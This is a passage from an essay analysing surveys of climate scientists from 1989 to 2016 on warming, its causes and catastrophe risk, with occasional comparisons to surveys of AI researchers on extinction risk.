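Stewart and colleagues next used K-means, a standard clustering method, to put scientists with similar answers into the same group. They included the 92 who had answered all parts of the question and compared three numbers for each person: the probability that the IPCC's range was right, the best estimate of the rate, and the width of the person's own range. The clustering separated out three people whose ranges averaged more than 2°C per decade, possibly because they had given a total change by mistake. The other 89 fell into three groups.

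| Group | Scientists | Mean probability that the IPCC's range was right | Mean best estimate, per decade | Mean width of own range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of the IPCC | 13 | 22% | 0.06°C | 0.30°C |
| Stressing uncertainty | 39 | 55% | 0.19°C | 0.57°C |
| Close to the IPCC | 37 | 85% | 0.33°C | 0.38°C |

Over a century, these best estimates come to about 0.6°C, 1.9°C and 3.3°C. The scientists who stressed uncertainty gave the widest ranges. On average, the bottom of their range was close to the bottom of the sceptics' range, and the top was close to the top of the range given by the IPCC's supporters. They were leaving open what both other groups expected more than they were predicting moderate warming.

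K-means divides any set of answers into as many groups as the analyst requests, even if opinion varies smoothly from one end to the other. The groups would therefore be expected to differ on the three numbers the team used to form them. They also differed on other questions, which is better evidence that they represented real points of view.

Respondents were also asked whose opinion on the rate of warming they would most respect, and they named 119 people. The climate modeller Syukuro Manabe and the climatologist Stephen Schneider were named most often, by 15 respondents each, but by none of the 13 sceptics. Four sceptics named Richard Lindzen, a prominent critic of the case for alarm, compared with three of the 76 scientists in the other two groups.

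The groups also reacted differently to four statements by well-known scientists, which the team presented without attribution. One was "There is little doubt among scientists that global mean temperature will increase." Overall, 62% agreed and 31% disagreed. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the sceptics averaged 2.2, those who stressed uncertainty 3.3, and those close to the IPCC 4.2.

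This result is odd because the statement is about what scientists in general believe, so the three groups, all from the same profession, could have given the same answer whatever they thought about warming. Instead, they tended to attribute their own opinion to their colleagues. The same thing happened with the statement that most of the scientific community would expect substantial effects from climate change. Half agreed and 31% disagreed. An expert's impression of what the field believes is evidently a poor substitute for a survey. That applies to the "large, quiet majority" of unworried AI researchers whom Chris Manning described to Andrew Ng, and equally to claims that the field is privately terrified.

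Nothing in the survey suggests that the sceptics knew less about the subject than the other scientists. All 13 said that much of their research dealt directly with climate change, as did 47 of the other 74 clustered scientists. Stewart and colleagues call this a weak tendency, and it may be due to chance, since they tested several such relationships on a small sample. In the 2023 AI survey, by contrast, people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

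The clearest difference between fields was that atmospheric scientists, whose training was closest to the question, were more likely to stress that the answer could be high or low. Sixteen of the 22 atmospheric scientists were in the group that stressed this uncertainty, compared with 23 of the 67 others.

### The same question in other samples

Disagreement about the amount of warming also appears in surveys that recruited people in quite different ways, except in the smallest. In 1989 David Slade questioned 21 scientists who knew the subject, and published the results in *A survey of informed opinion* (Slade, 1990). Seventeen expressed a strong belief in "the reality of a significant climate change". Asked about a global average change of 3°C to 5°C, 13 thought it was about right, three thought it was too high and two thought it was too low.

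But Slade did not give a date by which this change would occur, so two people who both called it about right could have had quite different rates in mind. He also did not report how he chose the 21 or how many others refused. Most of the 21 saw a moderate to high probability that uncertainties about things like clouds and oceans would "dramatically change" the predictions of climate models, which is hard to reconcile with confidence in a particular figure.

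The newsletter survey of March 1990 was much larger. The editors mailed a questionnaire to 1,500 researchers, chosen at random from 5,000 names they had compiled mainly from conference rosters, and got 331 replies from 41 countries. Nearly 40% of respondents put the chance of at least 2°C of greenhouse warming in the next century at 75% or more, including about 19% who put it above 90%. About 30% put it below 50%, including about 9% who put it below 10%.

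The 2°C threshold happens to match the low end of the range that the IPCC published a few months later, because 0.2°C per decade adds up to 2°C over a century. Someone who fully accepted that range and expected no controls on emissions would have considered warming of at least 2°C close to certain. Only about a fifth of the newsletter's respondents were that confident.

Gallup's respondents in October 1991 were even less confident. Twenty-two percent put the chance of 2°C of warming at 70% or more, and 26% put it below 30%. *Climate Scientists Agree on Warming, Disagree on Dangers* (Lichter, 2008), an article about a later repeat of the poll, reports that 47% gave at least even odds. That share rises to 56% when the 16% who said they did not know are excluded, compared with roughly 70% in the newsletter survey.

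The difference may come from who was asked or how they were asked. Gallup telephoned members of the American Meteorological Society and the American Geophysical Union, many of whom worked on other subjects, while the newsletter wrote to people from climate conferences and research bodies. Gallup also asked about "human-induced" warming within 50 to 100 years, which is a slightly stricter description. Neither survey provides a way to separate these explanations, but both found many scientists on each side of 50%.

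In 1991 Singer and Winston, of the Science and Environmental Policy Project, wrote to 102 of the IPCC report's contributors and reviewers, and 33 replied. The respondents tended to agree that the individual sections of the report reflected their views. But their best estimates of how much the planet would warm if greenhouse gases doubled in the next century ranged from 0.5°C to 5°C, with 2°C the most common. They disagreed even more about the past, attributing anything from none to all of the previous century's warming to the greenhouse effect.

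Scientists whose own estimates differed by a factor of ten could broadly endorse the same report because the IPCC had stated a range and listed what it did not know. Most of the 33 scientists accepted its conclusion that the warming could not yet be attributed to greenhouse gases, and they could do so whether they suspected that these gases had caused 10% of it or 90%.

Singer and Winston also sent their questionnaire to 24 members of the "Phoenix group", who had met in Arizona in October 1990 to discuss alternatives to the popular view of the greenhouse effect. About 14 replied. Their estimates for a doubling ranged from zero to 1.5°C. The highest was three times the lowest estimate from the IPCC's contributors and reviewers.

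### What they agreed on

To find out where scientists did agree, Stewart and colleagues combined 43 questions from five surveys: their own, Slade's, the newsletter's, Gallup's, and Singer and Winston's, without the Phoenix group. For each question, they took the percentage of respondents who chose the most popular answer, after merging the two kinds of agreement and the two kinds of disagreement on five-point scales. They then adjusted the scores because questions with fewer possible answers tend to produce larger majorities. The averages for the seven topics were as follows.

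| Topic | Questions | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that countries should adopt | 5 | 78.7% |
| Scientific principles and past climate trends | 3 | 72.2% |
| Confidence in scientific understanding and climate models | 15 | 72.0% |
| Factors that influence warming | 3 | 67.4% |
| Whether human-caused warming is occurring or will occur, and whether it exceeds natural variation | 6 | 63.7% |
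| Impacts of warming | 7 | 62.1% |
| Whether current evidence shows human-caused warming | 4 | 58.0% |

Ninety-six percent of the newsletter's respondents endorsed the greenhouse principle, the highest agreement on any single question. Average agreement across the questions on that topic is much lower, partly because a quarter of Gallup's respondents said they did not know whether temperatures had risen.

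In the third line of the table, scientists largely agreed that they did not understand the climate very well. Nine in ten of Gallup's respondents called the study of climate change an emerging science, and only 22% had a great deal of confidence that scientists understood the human sources of greenhouse gases. Three of the 33 IPCC contributors and reviewers thought that the climate record of the past 100 years had adequately validated the models.

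Scientists agreed least on whether the evidence at the time showed that people were warming the planet. In the Gallup poll, 41% said that it did. An average of 58% is weak agreement, because the most popular answer to a yes-or-no question must get at least 50% before any adjustment. The IPCC expected to wait at least a decade for a clear answer on whether people were causing the warming. Gallup's respondents were a little more hopeful. According to Lichter, 47% gave at least even odds that scientists would soon settle the debate about the human role.

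The index overstates how much climate scientists agreed, because Stewart and colleagues left out every question with more than five possible answers. They could find no fair way to score these questions, which were all about probabilities or amounts of change, and respondents disagreed widely on them. A question about the percentage chance of human extinction from AI would also have been left out, so a score from this table cannot be compared with the spread of answers in the AI surveys.

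Policy is at the top of the table, even though it is the topic furthest from the respondents' expertise. On SCIENCEnet, 75% rejected the statement that uncertainty made delay "the proper policy", and even the 13 sceptics leaned slightly against it. The newsletter's respondents generally agreed that countries should reduce emissions and halt deforestation. Stewart and colleagues suspected that this was the "empty agreement" they warned of, because the newsletter had asked whether countries should take steps now to reduce carbon dioxide emissions but had not specified any steps or their cost. Respondents could say yes whether they had in mind a modest efficiency standard or the closure of coal mines.

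None of the surveys presented the same scientists with a specific policy and its cost, so it is unclear whether they would still have agreed on a more detailed proposal. Scientists agreed more about acting than about whether the evidence showed human-caused warming, so support for action did not depend on a shared reading of the evidence. Stewart and colleagues suggest that many respondents favoured measures they thought worthwhile for reasons unrelated to the greenhouse effect. Caution would also explain the support, since a scientist who gives 2°C of warming only a 40% chance may still think it foolish to wait and see.

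### Who was asked, and who answered

We can't infer from any of these surveys what share of climate scientists held a given opinion. Stewart and colleagues did not know how many climate scientists there were, and there was no list to sample from. They concluded from a follow-up inquiry that fewer than 10% of the SCIENCEnet subscribers who read the invitation had replied, and they warned against drawing conclusions from the sizes of the three groups. The 13 sceptics were 15% of the scientists they sorted, but the true share in the field could have been 5% or 30%.

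The other samples had different faults. The newsletter's survey had a response rate of 22%. Singer and Winston's had a rate of 32%, and their group was so small that four or five people could shift a result by more than ten percentage points. Gallup's interviewers screened out students and broadcast meteorologists, but the report on the poll gave no response rate. By these standards, the 2023 AI survey is better than any of the climate surveys, because it had 2,778 respondents and a published comparison between them and people who had not taken part.

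The climate surveys are more credible together because they had different flaws. A bulletin board, a mailing list and a telephone poll would probably not attract the same unrepresentative people, and all three produced a wide spread of answers on the amount of warming. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the survey methods did not entirely explain the disagreement. That seems right about the existence of the spread, though not about its exact size.

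People who cited the surveys introduced further errors. Stewart and colleagues criticised Greenpeace for overstating the results of its 1992 poll, and commentators on the other side made worse mistakes. In September 1992, according to the media watchdog FAIR, the columnist George Will wrote that 53% of the scientists in a recent Gallup poll did not believe warming had occurred. In that poll, 60% had said that average temperatures had risen.

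According to a rebuttal from the Environmental Defense Fund, quoted on a message board by scr4 (2004), 66% of the scientists Gallup surveyed in 1991 believed that human-caused warming was already occurring. This figure needs some care because it is second-hand and well above the 41% who said that the evidence substantiated such warming. Both figures could be correct if Gallup asked separately about belief and about evidence, as the team that repeated its questions in 2007 did. A scientist can suspect from theory and models that human-caused warming is happening while accepting that the measurements do not yet prove it. If the 66% is right, about a quarter of the scientists surveyed were in that position.

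## How climate scientists' answers changed from 1996 to 2016

Dennis Bray, a sociologist, and Hans von Storch, a climate scientist, surveyed climate scientists five times between 1996 and 2016, producing the longest record of how opinions in the field changed after the early 1990s. Before writing the first questionnaire, they interviewed 43 scientists in the United States, Canada and Germany and drew their questions from the issues that kept coming up.

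| Survey | How they reached scientists | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | By post, in five countries | 546 | About 40% |
| 2003 | Through announcements of a password-protected website | 558 | Unknown |
| 2008 | By email, to 2,059 working addresses | 375 | 18% |
| 2013 | By email, to 4,491 working addresses | 286 | 6% |
| 2015/16 | By email, to 3,879 working addresses | 651 | 17% |

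Nobody had a complete list of climate scientists, so Bray and von Storch worked from whatever lists they could find. *The Perspectives of Climate Scientists on Global Climate Change* (Bray and von Storch, 2007) calls the 1996 sampling "less than ideal". They picked 500 North Americans from a mailing list by institution and discipline, and the German Meteorological Society drew most of the German sample to protect its members' privacy. The 2007 paper puts the response rate at about 40%. *A Response to RealClimate Concerning A New Survey of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2008) puts it at about 30%, but the higher figure fits their counts better. They sent 500 questionnaires to North America, 500 to Germany and 240 to Italy. Danish scientists returned 33, at a rate of about 30%, which implies that roughly 110 were sent to Denmark. The 546 replies therefore came from about 1,350 questionnaires,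 a response rate of about 40%.

Americans made up 27% of respondents in 1996, 67% in 2003, 39% in 2008, 52% in 2013 and 23% in 2015/16. The share rose in 2003 partly because the questionnaire was only in English that year, whereas Europeans had received the 1996 version in their own languages. Acceptance of human-caused warming rose from each survey to the next, whether the American share went up or down, so nationality cannot explain the whole trend.

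### Warming and its cause, 1996 and 2003

Most questions used a seven-point scale. In the first two surveys, scientists rated their agreement with statements about warming and its cause from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree).

In 1996, 62% of the climate scientists surveyed agreed with the statement "We can say for certain that global warming is a process already underway," and 24% disagreed. By 2003, 81% agreed and 12% disagreed. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, fell from 1.68 to 1.53 points, so the scientists' answers had also moved somewhat closer together.

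Between 1996 and 2003, climate scientists became more likely to agree that humans cause most climate change, but their answers remained about as spread out. In 1996, 40% agreed that "Climate change is mostly the result of anthropogenic causes" and 44% disagreed. In 2003, 53% agreed and 29% disagreed. The mean answer moved towards agreement, from 4.17 to 3.62, while the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84. Mild disagreement (answers of 5 or 6) fell from 34% to 19%, but 10% of respondents disagreed strongly in both years. The average opinion in a field can evidently shift considerably without reducing the share who strongly disagree. Bray and von Storch concluded from the two surveys that the matter was "far from being settled".

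The statement about cause is also vague about which climate change it refers to. A scientist thinking of the ice ages could reject it and still believe that people had caused all the warming since 1950. Quiggin (2005), in his blog post *a request for help*, identified this item in the 2003 survey as the source of a press claim that 25% of climate scientists doubted human-caused climate change. A reader, Brian Bahnisch, called the question too open-ended.

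Another item in the same surveys suggests that the reader was right. In 1996, 74% of respondents agreed that global warming would definitely occur at some time unless people changed their behaviour. Since 44% rejected the statement about cause, at least 18% gave both answers. These scientists accepted that people would warm the planet, so they were not denying the greenhouse effect. They may have thought that natural causes still dominated in 1996, or read "climate change" as covering all of the earth's history.

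In 1996, more scientists agreed that warming would come (74%) than that it had already begun (62%). By 2003 the gap had closed, with 78% agreeing with the first statement and 81% with the second.

### The leaked password

Bray and von Storch announced the 2003 survey in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*, on a climate mailing list and through institutes in Germany and Denmark. They gave out a password to keep out the general public. In September 2008 the NASA scientist Gavin Schmidt complained on the blog RealClimate that the password and web address had gone out on a mailing list of climate sceptics. Other critics had pointed out that one person could reply several times.

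Bray and von Storch answered that people at the alarmed end of the debate could have done the same. They also compared the 2003 answers with those from 1996 and found no detectable difference on 34 of the 67 shared questions. The comparison is a weak defence because it cannot distinguish a change in who replied from a change in what scientists thought, and the two changes could have cancelled each other out.

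A better defence is that an influx of sceptics would have lowered agreement, and agreement rose. The leak therefore cannot explain the rise and may have hidden part of it. But it might explain why the spread of answers on human causes did not shrink. If 30 of the 530 people who answered that question were outsiders who strongly disagreed, removing them would lower the standard deviation from 1.84 to 1.69, a little below its 1996 level. Nobody knows how many outsiders replied, if any did.

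### New questions from 2008

*CliSci2008* (Bray and von Storch, 2010) describes a third, more controlled survey. Each scientist received an individual invitation, and a second reply from the same person replaced the first. The names came from the ten climate journals with the highest citation ratings, the papers that the historian Naomi Oreskes had used in a 2004 study of the consensus, and staff lists on institutes' websites. The response rate was 27% among journal authors, 19% among institute staff and 10% among the people on Oreskes' list, some of whom wrote back to say they were not climate scientists.

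This was still a convenience sample, meaning the researchers surveyed people they could easily reach instead of a random sample of the whole field.

Bray and von Storch also rewrote their two central questions and reversed the scale, so that 7 now meant the greatest conviction. They asked how convinced scientists were that climate change, "whether natural or anthropogenic", was occurring, rather than whether global warming was under way. The new claim is easier to accept, since even someone who thought the planet was cooling could have answered 7. On the cause, they asked how convinced scientists were that people were responsible for "most of recent or near future climate change". This wording excludes the ice ages, but a scientist could agree with it while thinking that human influence did not dominate yet but soon would.

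The table shows the results on human causes, with the 1996 and 2003 scores reversed so that a higher number always means greater acceptance.

| Survey | Wording | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Climate change is mostly human-caused | 3.83 | 1.80 |
| 2003 | Same | 4.38 | 1.84 |
| 2008 | Most recent or near-future change is human-caused | 5.68 | 1.43 |
| 2013 | Same | 5.74 | 1.60 |
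| 2015/16 | Same | 5.97 | 1.36 |

The mean rose by 1.3 points between 2003 and 2008, more than twice the rise between the first two surveys. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. On two questions that stayed nearly the same, the 2008 respondents were, if anything, a little more cautious about the state of knowledge than those in 2003. Scientists' rating of how well models handled clouds fell from 3.22 to 2.75 out of 7, and their agreement that science could reasonably assess the effects of greenhouse gases fell from 4.84 to 4.66.

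The question wording stayed the same from 2008 onwards, so comparisons are safer. Acceptance of human causes changed little between 2008 and 2013, then rose slightly. In *A survey of the perceptions of climate scientists 2013* (Bray and von Storch, 2014), 81% of respondents chose one of the three most convinced answers and 11% chose one of the three least convinced. In *The Bray and von Storch 5th International Survey of Climate Scientists 2015/2016* (2016), the figures were 87% and 6%. The mean answer on whether climate change was occurring at all rose from 6.44 in 2008 to 6.65 in 2015/16, when 79% of respondents gave the highest possible answer. The standard deviation tends to shrink when answers cluster near the end of a scale, so some of the narrowing since 2003 is a by-product of higher means.

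### How much of the warming

The last two surveys included a more precise question that avoids most of these wording problems. Bray and von Storch asked what percentage of the warming since 1850 respondents attributed to human causes. In 2013 the mean answer was 71%, and 82% of respondents attributed more than half of the warming to people. In 2015/16, when respondents chose among five ranges, 84% put the human share above half.

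In 1991, Singer and Winston's respondents attributed anything from none to all of the previous century's warming to the greenhouse effect. Answers in 2013 still ranged from 0 to 100%, but agreement had grown. Two-thirds of the scientists now said 70, 80 or 90%, while 1.5% said zero.

In the 2013 survey, about 66% of scientists also said they had become more confident since 2007 in the IPCC's finding that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. They may have misremembered their past opinions, but this answer has an advantage over a comparison between surveys because it compares each person with their earlier self.

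The weakness of the 2013 survey is its low response rate, which Bray and von Storch round up to 7%. They reasonably argue that low rates are normal in online surveys of specialists and indicate only a risk of inaccuracy. They also say that scientists who chose not to take part should not criticise the results, but this misses the point, because the results are uncertain due to those scientists' absence. Schmidt had suggested on RealClimate that scientists who saw their answers misused would be less keen to reply next time. The 2015/16 survey had a much higher response rate and gave similar results, so the 2013 figures are less likely to have come from an unusual group of volunteers.

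### Doubts about clouds

In 2008, Schmidt complained mainly that many questions were too imprecise to interpret. For example, Bray and von Storch had asked whether knowledge was good enough for a "reasonable assessment" of the effects of turbulence, without saying what the assessment was for. Turbulence matters a great deal to how heat moves in the ocean but very little to some other problems. In a comment under Bray and von Storch's reply, Bray argued that questions precise enough for every specialty would make the questionnaire much longer and leave fewer people able to answer each part. Both points are reasonable, and the ratings are better evidence of broad confidence than of opinion on any particular scientific problem.

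In May 2014, Joseph Bast of the Heartland Institute and the satellite researcher Roy Spencer cited the surveys in the *Wall Street Journal* as evidence that most climate scientists rejected the consensus on the reliability of data and models. They added that scientists did not think they understood clouds well enough to predict future climate change. Bray (2014), in *Misrepresentation of Bray and von Storch survey*, called these claims "inaccurate if not outright false". Respondents did give models low marks for clouds, but considerably higher marks for simulating future temperatures. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.09, so a scientist's rating of how models handled clouds barely predicted the same scientist's rating of their temperature forecasts.

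A reader replied that this was incoherent, since clouds strongly affect temperature. But a model can misplace clouds and still get the direction and rough size of a change in global average temperature right. The reader did have a point, because clouds are one of the main reasons estimates of future warming differ. Scientists could be confident that people had caused most of the past warming while being much less confident about how much was to come.

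In 2007, Bray and von Storch gave too much weight to one rating, scientists' agreement that science could assess the effects of greenhouse gases. They advised readers to keep scientists' professed lack of understanding of these gases in mind when interpreting the answers about human causes. Yet agreement had risen from 4.47 in 1996 to 4.84 in 2003. They called this rise statistically insignificant, apparently because someone copied the standard error, 0.093, into the column for the p-value. The appendix gives a p-value below 0.001. By 2015/16 the rating had reached 5.53.

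### Gallup's questions again

The shift is hard to measure from the Bray and von Storch surveys alone because their wording and samples changed. A 2007 survey allows a more direct comparison because it repeated several of Gallup's 1991 questions word for word. The polling company Harris Interactive conducted it for the Statistical Assessment Service at George Mason University. Between March and May, it collected answers by post from 489 members of the same two societies that Gallup had used.

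Lichter reports that 97% of respondents said average global temperatures had increased over the past century, up from 60% in 1991. The share who thought the available evidence substantiated human-caused warming rose from 41% to 74%. When Harris asked what respondents personally believed, 84% said human-caused warming was occurring, 5% said human activity did not contribute to warming, and the rest were unsure.

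Lichter wrote that belief in human-caused warming had "more than doubled" since 1991. He seems to have compared the 84% who believed in it in 2007 with the 41% who thought in 1991 that the evidence substantiated it. On the matching question about the evidence, the share rose from 41% to 74%, a large increase but less than a doubling. If the Environmental Defense Fund was right that 66% of Gallup's respondents already believed in human-caused warming, belief rose by only 18 percentage points, while confidence in the evidence rose by 33.

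The surveys differed in their samples and methods. Harris sampled only scientists listed in the directory *American Men and Women of Science* and contacted them by post, while Gallup used the telephone. Lichter gives no response rate. Part of the rise from 60% to 97% also comes from Gallup's many "don't know" answers. Excluding those, Gallup's figure was already 80%.

Answers about the amount of future warming changed much less. In 2007, 56% of the scientists surveyed gave at least even odds that the planet would warm by 2°C or more within 50 to 100 years, compared with 47% in 1991. Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises the 1991 figure to 56% as well. The scientists had largely come to agree on what was happening to the climate and why, but were still nearly as divided on how much the planet would warm.

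### Who counts as a climate scientist

The best-known figure from this period, 97%, comes from very few people. In *Examining the scientific consensus on climate change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) invited 10,257 earth scientists to answer a short online questionnaire and received 3,146 replies (31%). Ninety percent of respondents said average global temperatures had risen since before 1800, and 82% said human activity was a "significant contributing factor" in changing them.

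Agreement rose with expertise. Among economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, 47% thought human activity was a significant factor, compared with 64% of meteorologists. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against climate science, gives 77% for respondents who were not climatologists and did not publish research. Agreement was highest among climate scientists who had written more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Of the 77 who answered the question, 75 (97%) said yes.

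Even if the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the group is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, which would still be an overwhelming majority. But a scientist who attributed only a third of the warming to people could also agree that they were a "significant contributing factor." In a 2013 survey by Bray and von Storch, 97% of respondents attributed at least 20% of the warming to people, but only 82% attributed more than half.

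In *Survey* (2009), the University of Illinois at Chicago's announcement of the results, Doran suggested an explanation for the gradient: the more people know about climate science, the more likely they are to accept global warming and the human contribution to it. He noted that meteorologists mostly study short-term phenomena. Another possibility is that people who already accept human-caused warming are more likely to choose a career studying it, or find it easier to publish. The same doubt applies to the high risk estimates of AI safety specialists.

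For climate, the earlier surveys give some reason to prefer Doran's explanation. In the 1991 survey by Stewart and colleagues, specialists were, if anything, slightly more likely than others to be sceptical. If self-selection alone had produced the 2009 pattern, a similar pattern would probably have appeared in 1991. But the 1991 sample was small, and the field became more politically charged between 1991 and 2009, which may have changed who entered it.

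### The evidence that arrived between the surveys

In 1990 the IPCC could not rule out natural variability as the cause of the warming. Temperatures since then have made that explanation much harder to defend. In NASA's temperature series, 1998 was the warmest year measured up to then, 2005 and 2010 were warmer, and 2014 and 2015 each set a new record.

Researchers also resolved a conflict between satellite and surface temperature records. Satellites have measured the temperature of the lower atmosphere since 1979 by detecting the microwaves that oxygen gives off. During the 1990s a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, including Spencer, found almost no warming in the satellite data, while thermometers on the ground showed a clear rise. This was one of the strongest scientific arguments for doubt. Other researchers then found errors in the team's analysis. The satellites had slowly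 lost height, which made the air seem cooler than it was, and the team had wrongly corrected for changes in the time of day when the satellites passed over each place. In 2006 a US government review concluded that the global satellite and surface records no longer disagreed significantly.

Attribution studies tested possible causes of the warming by looking for the pattern each would leave. A brighter sun should warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it. Greenhouse gases should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, and balloons and satellites recorded that pattern, although ozone loss also contributed to the cooling. Modellers also compared simulations with and without human emissions. Simulations with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun, did not reproduce the warming of the late 20th century.

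As this work accumulated, the IPCC strengthened its conclusions. In 1995 it found that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and it raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it concluded that people had "extremely likely" caused more than half of the warming since 1951. Scientists' survey answers broadly followed this sequence. In 1996, shortly after the first of these statements, respondents were almost evenly divided on whether climate change was mostly human-caused. In 2003, two years after the IPCC first attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, a majority agreed that it was.

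Scientists' answers changed most on the questions that this evidence addressed. They changed much less on the chance of 2°C of future warming, which no measurement could yet settle, and the rating for clouds rose only from 3.06 in 1996 to 3.40 in 2015/16. If scientists had simply grown used to the idea of global warming, their answers to all these questions would probably have risen together. The possibility that many of them deferred to the IPCC is harder to rule out, because the IPCC was also firm about past warming and cautious about clouds. But in 1990 the IPCC had declined to attribute the warming to people, and it changed its position only after the temperature record had lengthened and the attribution studies had appeared.

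## What climate experts said about catastrophe

AI researchers who estimate the chance of extinction all accept that AI exists and is improving, but they disagree about how likely it is to end very badly. The closest question for climate scientists is how likely warming is to bring disaster. A scientist can think disaster improbable without doubting the greenhouse effect.

Both questions concern the tail of a distribution, the outcomes that are much worse than the expected one and usually less likely. Tails are hard to study in either field because the event would happen once, on one planet, so nobody can count how often it occurs, and because its probability depends partly on what people do to prevent it.

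### A runaway greenhouse effect

In December 1991 and January 1992, Greenpeace International surveyed 400 scientists, including everyone who had worked on the IPCC's 1990 report and others who had published relevant papers in *Science* or *Nature* during 1991. According to Stewart and colleagues, 113 (28%) replied.

Greenpeace asked whether there would be a "point-of-no-return" at which business-as-usual policies would "run a serious risk of instigating a runaway greenhouse effect". Fifteen scientists (13%) answered "probably", 36 (32%) "possibly" and 53 (47%) "probably not". The other nine gave a different answer or none.

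Greenpeace added the first two groups together and announced that almost half of the scientists believed a runaway greenhouse effect was possible unless emissions fell. Its representative Jeremy Leggett said the result showed a fear, among a growing number of climate scientists, of "complete ecological collapse". Stewart and colleagues objected that neither fear nor ecological collapse appeared in the question, and that a single survey cannot show whether the number of people holding an opinion is growing.

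Even the "almost half" figure is weaker than it sounds. A scientist who answered "possibly" accepted only that a serious risk might arise at some point, and could still have thought a runaway effect very unlikely. The term "runaway" is also ambiguous. Planetary scientists use it for a process that ends with the oceans evaporating, as may have happened on Venus, while other people use it loosely for any warming that feeds on itself. Greenpeace's wording did not make clear which meaning applied.

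Greenpeace's tally has no category for a flat "no", so the 47% who answered "probably not" could include scientists who ruled the danger out and others who gave it a 10% or 20% chance. An AI researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could choose either "possibly" or "probably not" on a scale like this one.

### Devastation and danger

In 1996 and 2003, Bray and von Storch asked about a smaller catastrophe. Respondents had to assume that climate change would occur and say whether it would come fast enough to devastate unprepared parts of the world. The table shows the percentage who chose each point on the scale.

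| Survey | 1 (strongly agree) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (strongly disagree) | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7 | 10 | 19 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 1 |
| 2003 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

In 1996, 36% agreed and 47% disagreed. By 2003, 44% agreed and 30% disagreed. Disagreement fell partly because more people skipped the question, but among those who answered, agreement still rose to 49%.

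Opinion was almost as divided as it would have been if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points on the scale. The standard deviation was 1.75 in 1996 and 1.81 in 2003, compared with 2.0 for an even split.

Answers about human causes varied just as much in those years, and their average shifted only slightly more. So up to 2003, these surveys give no sign that scientists disagreed more about catastrophe than about human causes.

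Part of the spread may come from the wording, which combined a claim about speed with a claim about harm. A scientist who expected rising seas to ruin low-lying countries over two centuries would have had to disagree, because the change would not be sudden.

Simpler questions about harm produced more agreement. In 2003, Bray and von Storch asked to what degree climate change would have detrimental effects for some societies, and the mean answer was 2.25 on a scale from 1 (a great degree) to 7 (none at all). When they asked to what degree anyone could explicitly state what those effects would be, the mean was 4.22, slightly on the doubtful side. Respondents also expected less harm to their own society than to others, and Bray and von Storch remarked that scientists seemed to place the catastrophe somewhere other than where they lived.

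When asked an open question about the most pressing issue facing humanity, only 5.6% of the climate scientists surveyed in 1996 and 7.9% in 2003 named climate change or global warming. Population pressure came first both times, with 50% and 22%. Yet the 2003 respondents leaned clearly towards calling climate change one of humanity's leading problems, with a mean of 2.92 on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Similarly, few AI researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry, but that is weak evidence that the rest dismissed it.

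By 2007 scientists agreed much more about the cause of warming than about how dangerous it was. Lichter reports that 84% of those in that year's Harris survey believed human-caused warming was occurring. Asked about the danger that climate change would pose to the earth over the next 50 to 100 years on current trends, 41% called it very great, 44% moderate and 13% relatively little.

No single level of danger attracted a majority, but 85% of the scientists saw at least moderate danger, as large a majority as agreed that humans were causing warming. Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the wording, since two scientists who expected the same floods and droughts could have chosen different terms, such as "moderate" and "very great". The scientists agreed more about how hard the changes would be to manage, with 70% answering "very difficult" and only 5% "not very difficult". Lichter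 gives no 1991 figures for either question, so we cannot tell whether opinion had changed.

### The chance of losing a quarter of world income

Expert elicitations avoid some of these problems because the interviewer defines an event and asks for its probability. In the best-known example on climate damage, *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the Yale economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts in depth and described the range of their estimates as "enormous".

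He gave them three scenarios: warming of 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, he asked how much world income would be lost and how likely a catastrophic loss of 25% or more was. *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2015) reports that for 3°C by 2090 the median probability of catastrophe was 0.5%, so at least half of the experts gave that figure or lower. A few gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 4.8%.

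*Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) reports the loss estimates of the 18 experts who completed that part of the interview. Each expert gave a low, a best and a high estimate, with a 1-in-10 chance that the loss would exceed the high one. The table shows each discipline's average as a percentage of world output. Most of the "other social scientists" were mainstream economists.

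| Group | Best estimate, 3°C by 2090 | High figure, 3°C by 2090 | High figure, 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| Other social scientists | 1.5% | 4.4% | 12.7% |

The natural scientists' best estimate was nearly nine times that of the mainstream group, but the gap depends on very few people. Howard and Sylvan count five natural scientists among the 19, yet the averages in the table exactly match the average answers of just two respondents, whose best estimates for 3°C were 21% and 5%. The environmental economists' average also depends heavily on one person, who expected a loss of 16.3%. The interviews show that some experts held very different views, but there are too few interviews to show how far natural scientists as a profession disagreed with economists.

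The experts' estimates differed partly because they disagreed about what counts as a loss. Experts who predicted more damage tended to place a larger share of it outside the standard national accounts, which omit things such as the extinction of species. Two experts could therefore expect the same physical changes and still give different percentages.

Most of the experts, optimists and pessimists alike, did agree that a bad surprise could be larger than a good one. Each had given a low, a best and a high estimate for each temperature, and Roughgarden and Schneider checked the 36 sets of estimates for 3°C and 6°C by 2090. In 27 of them, the high estimate was further from the best estimate than the low one was.

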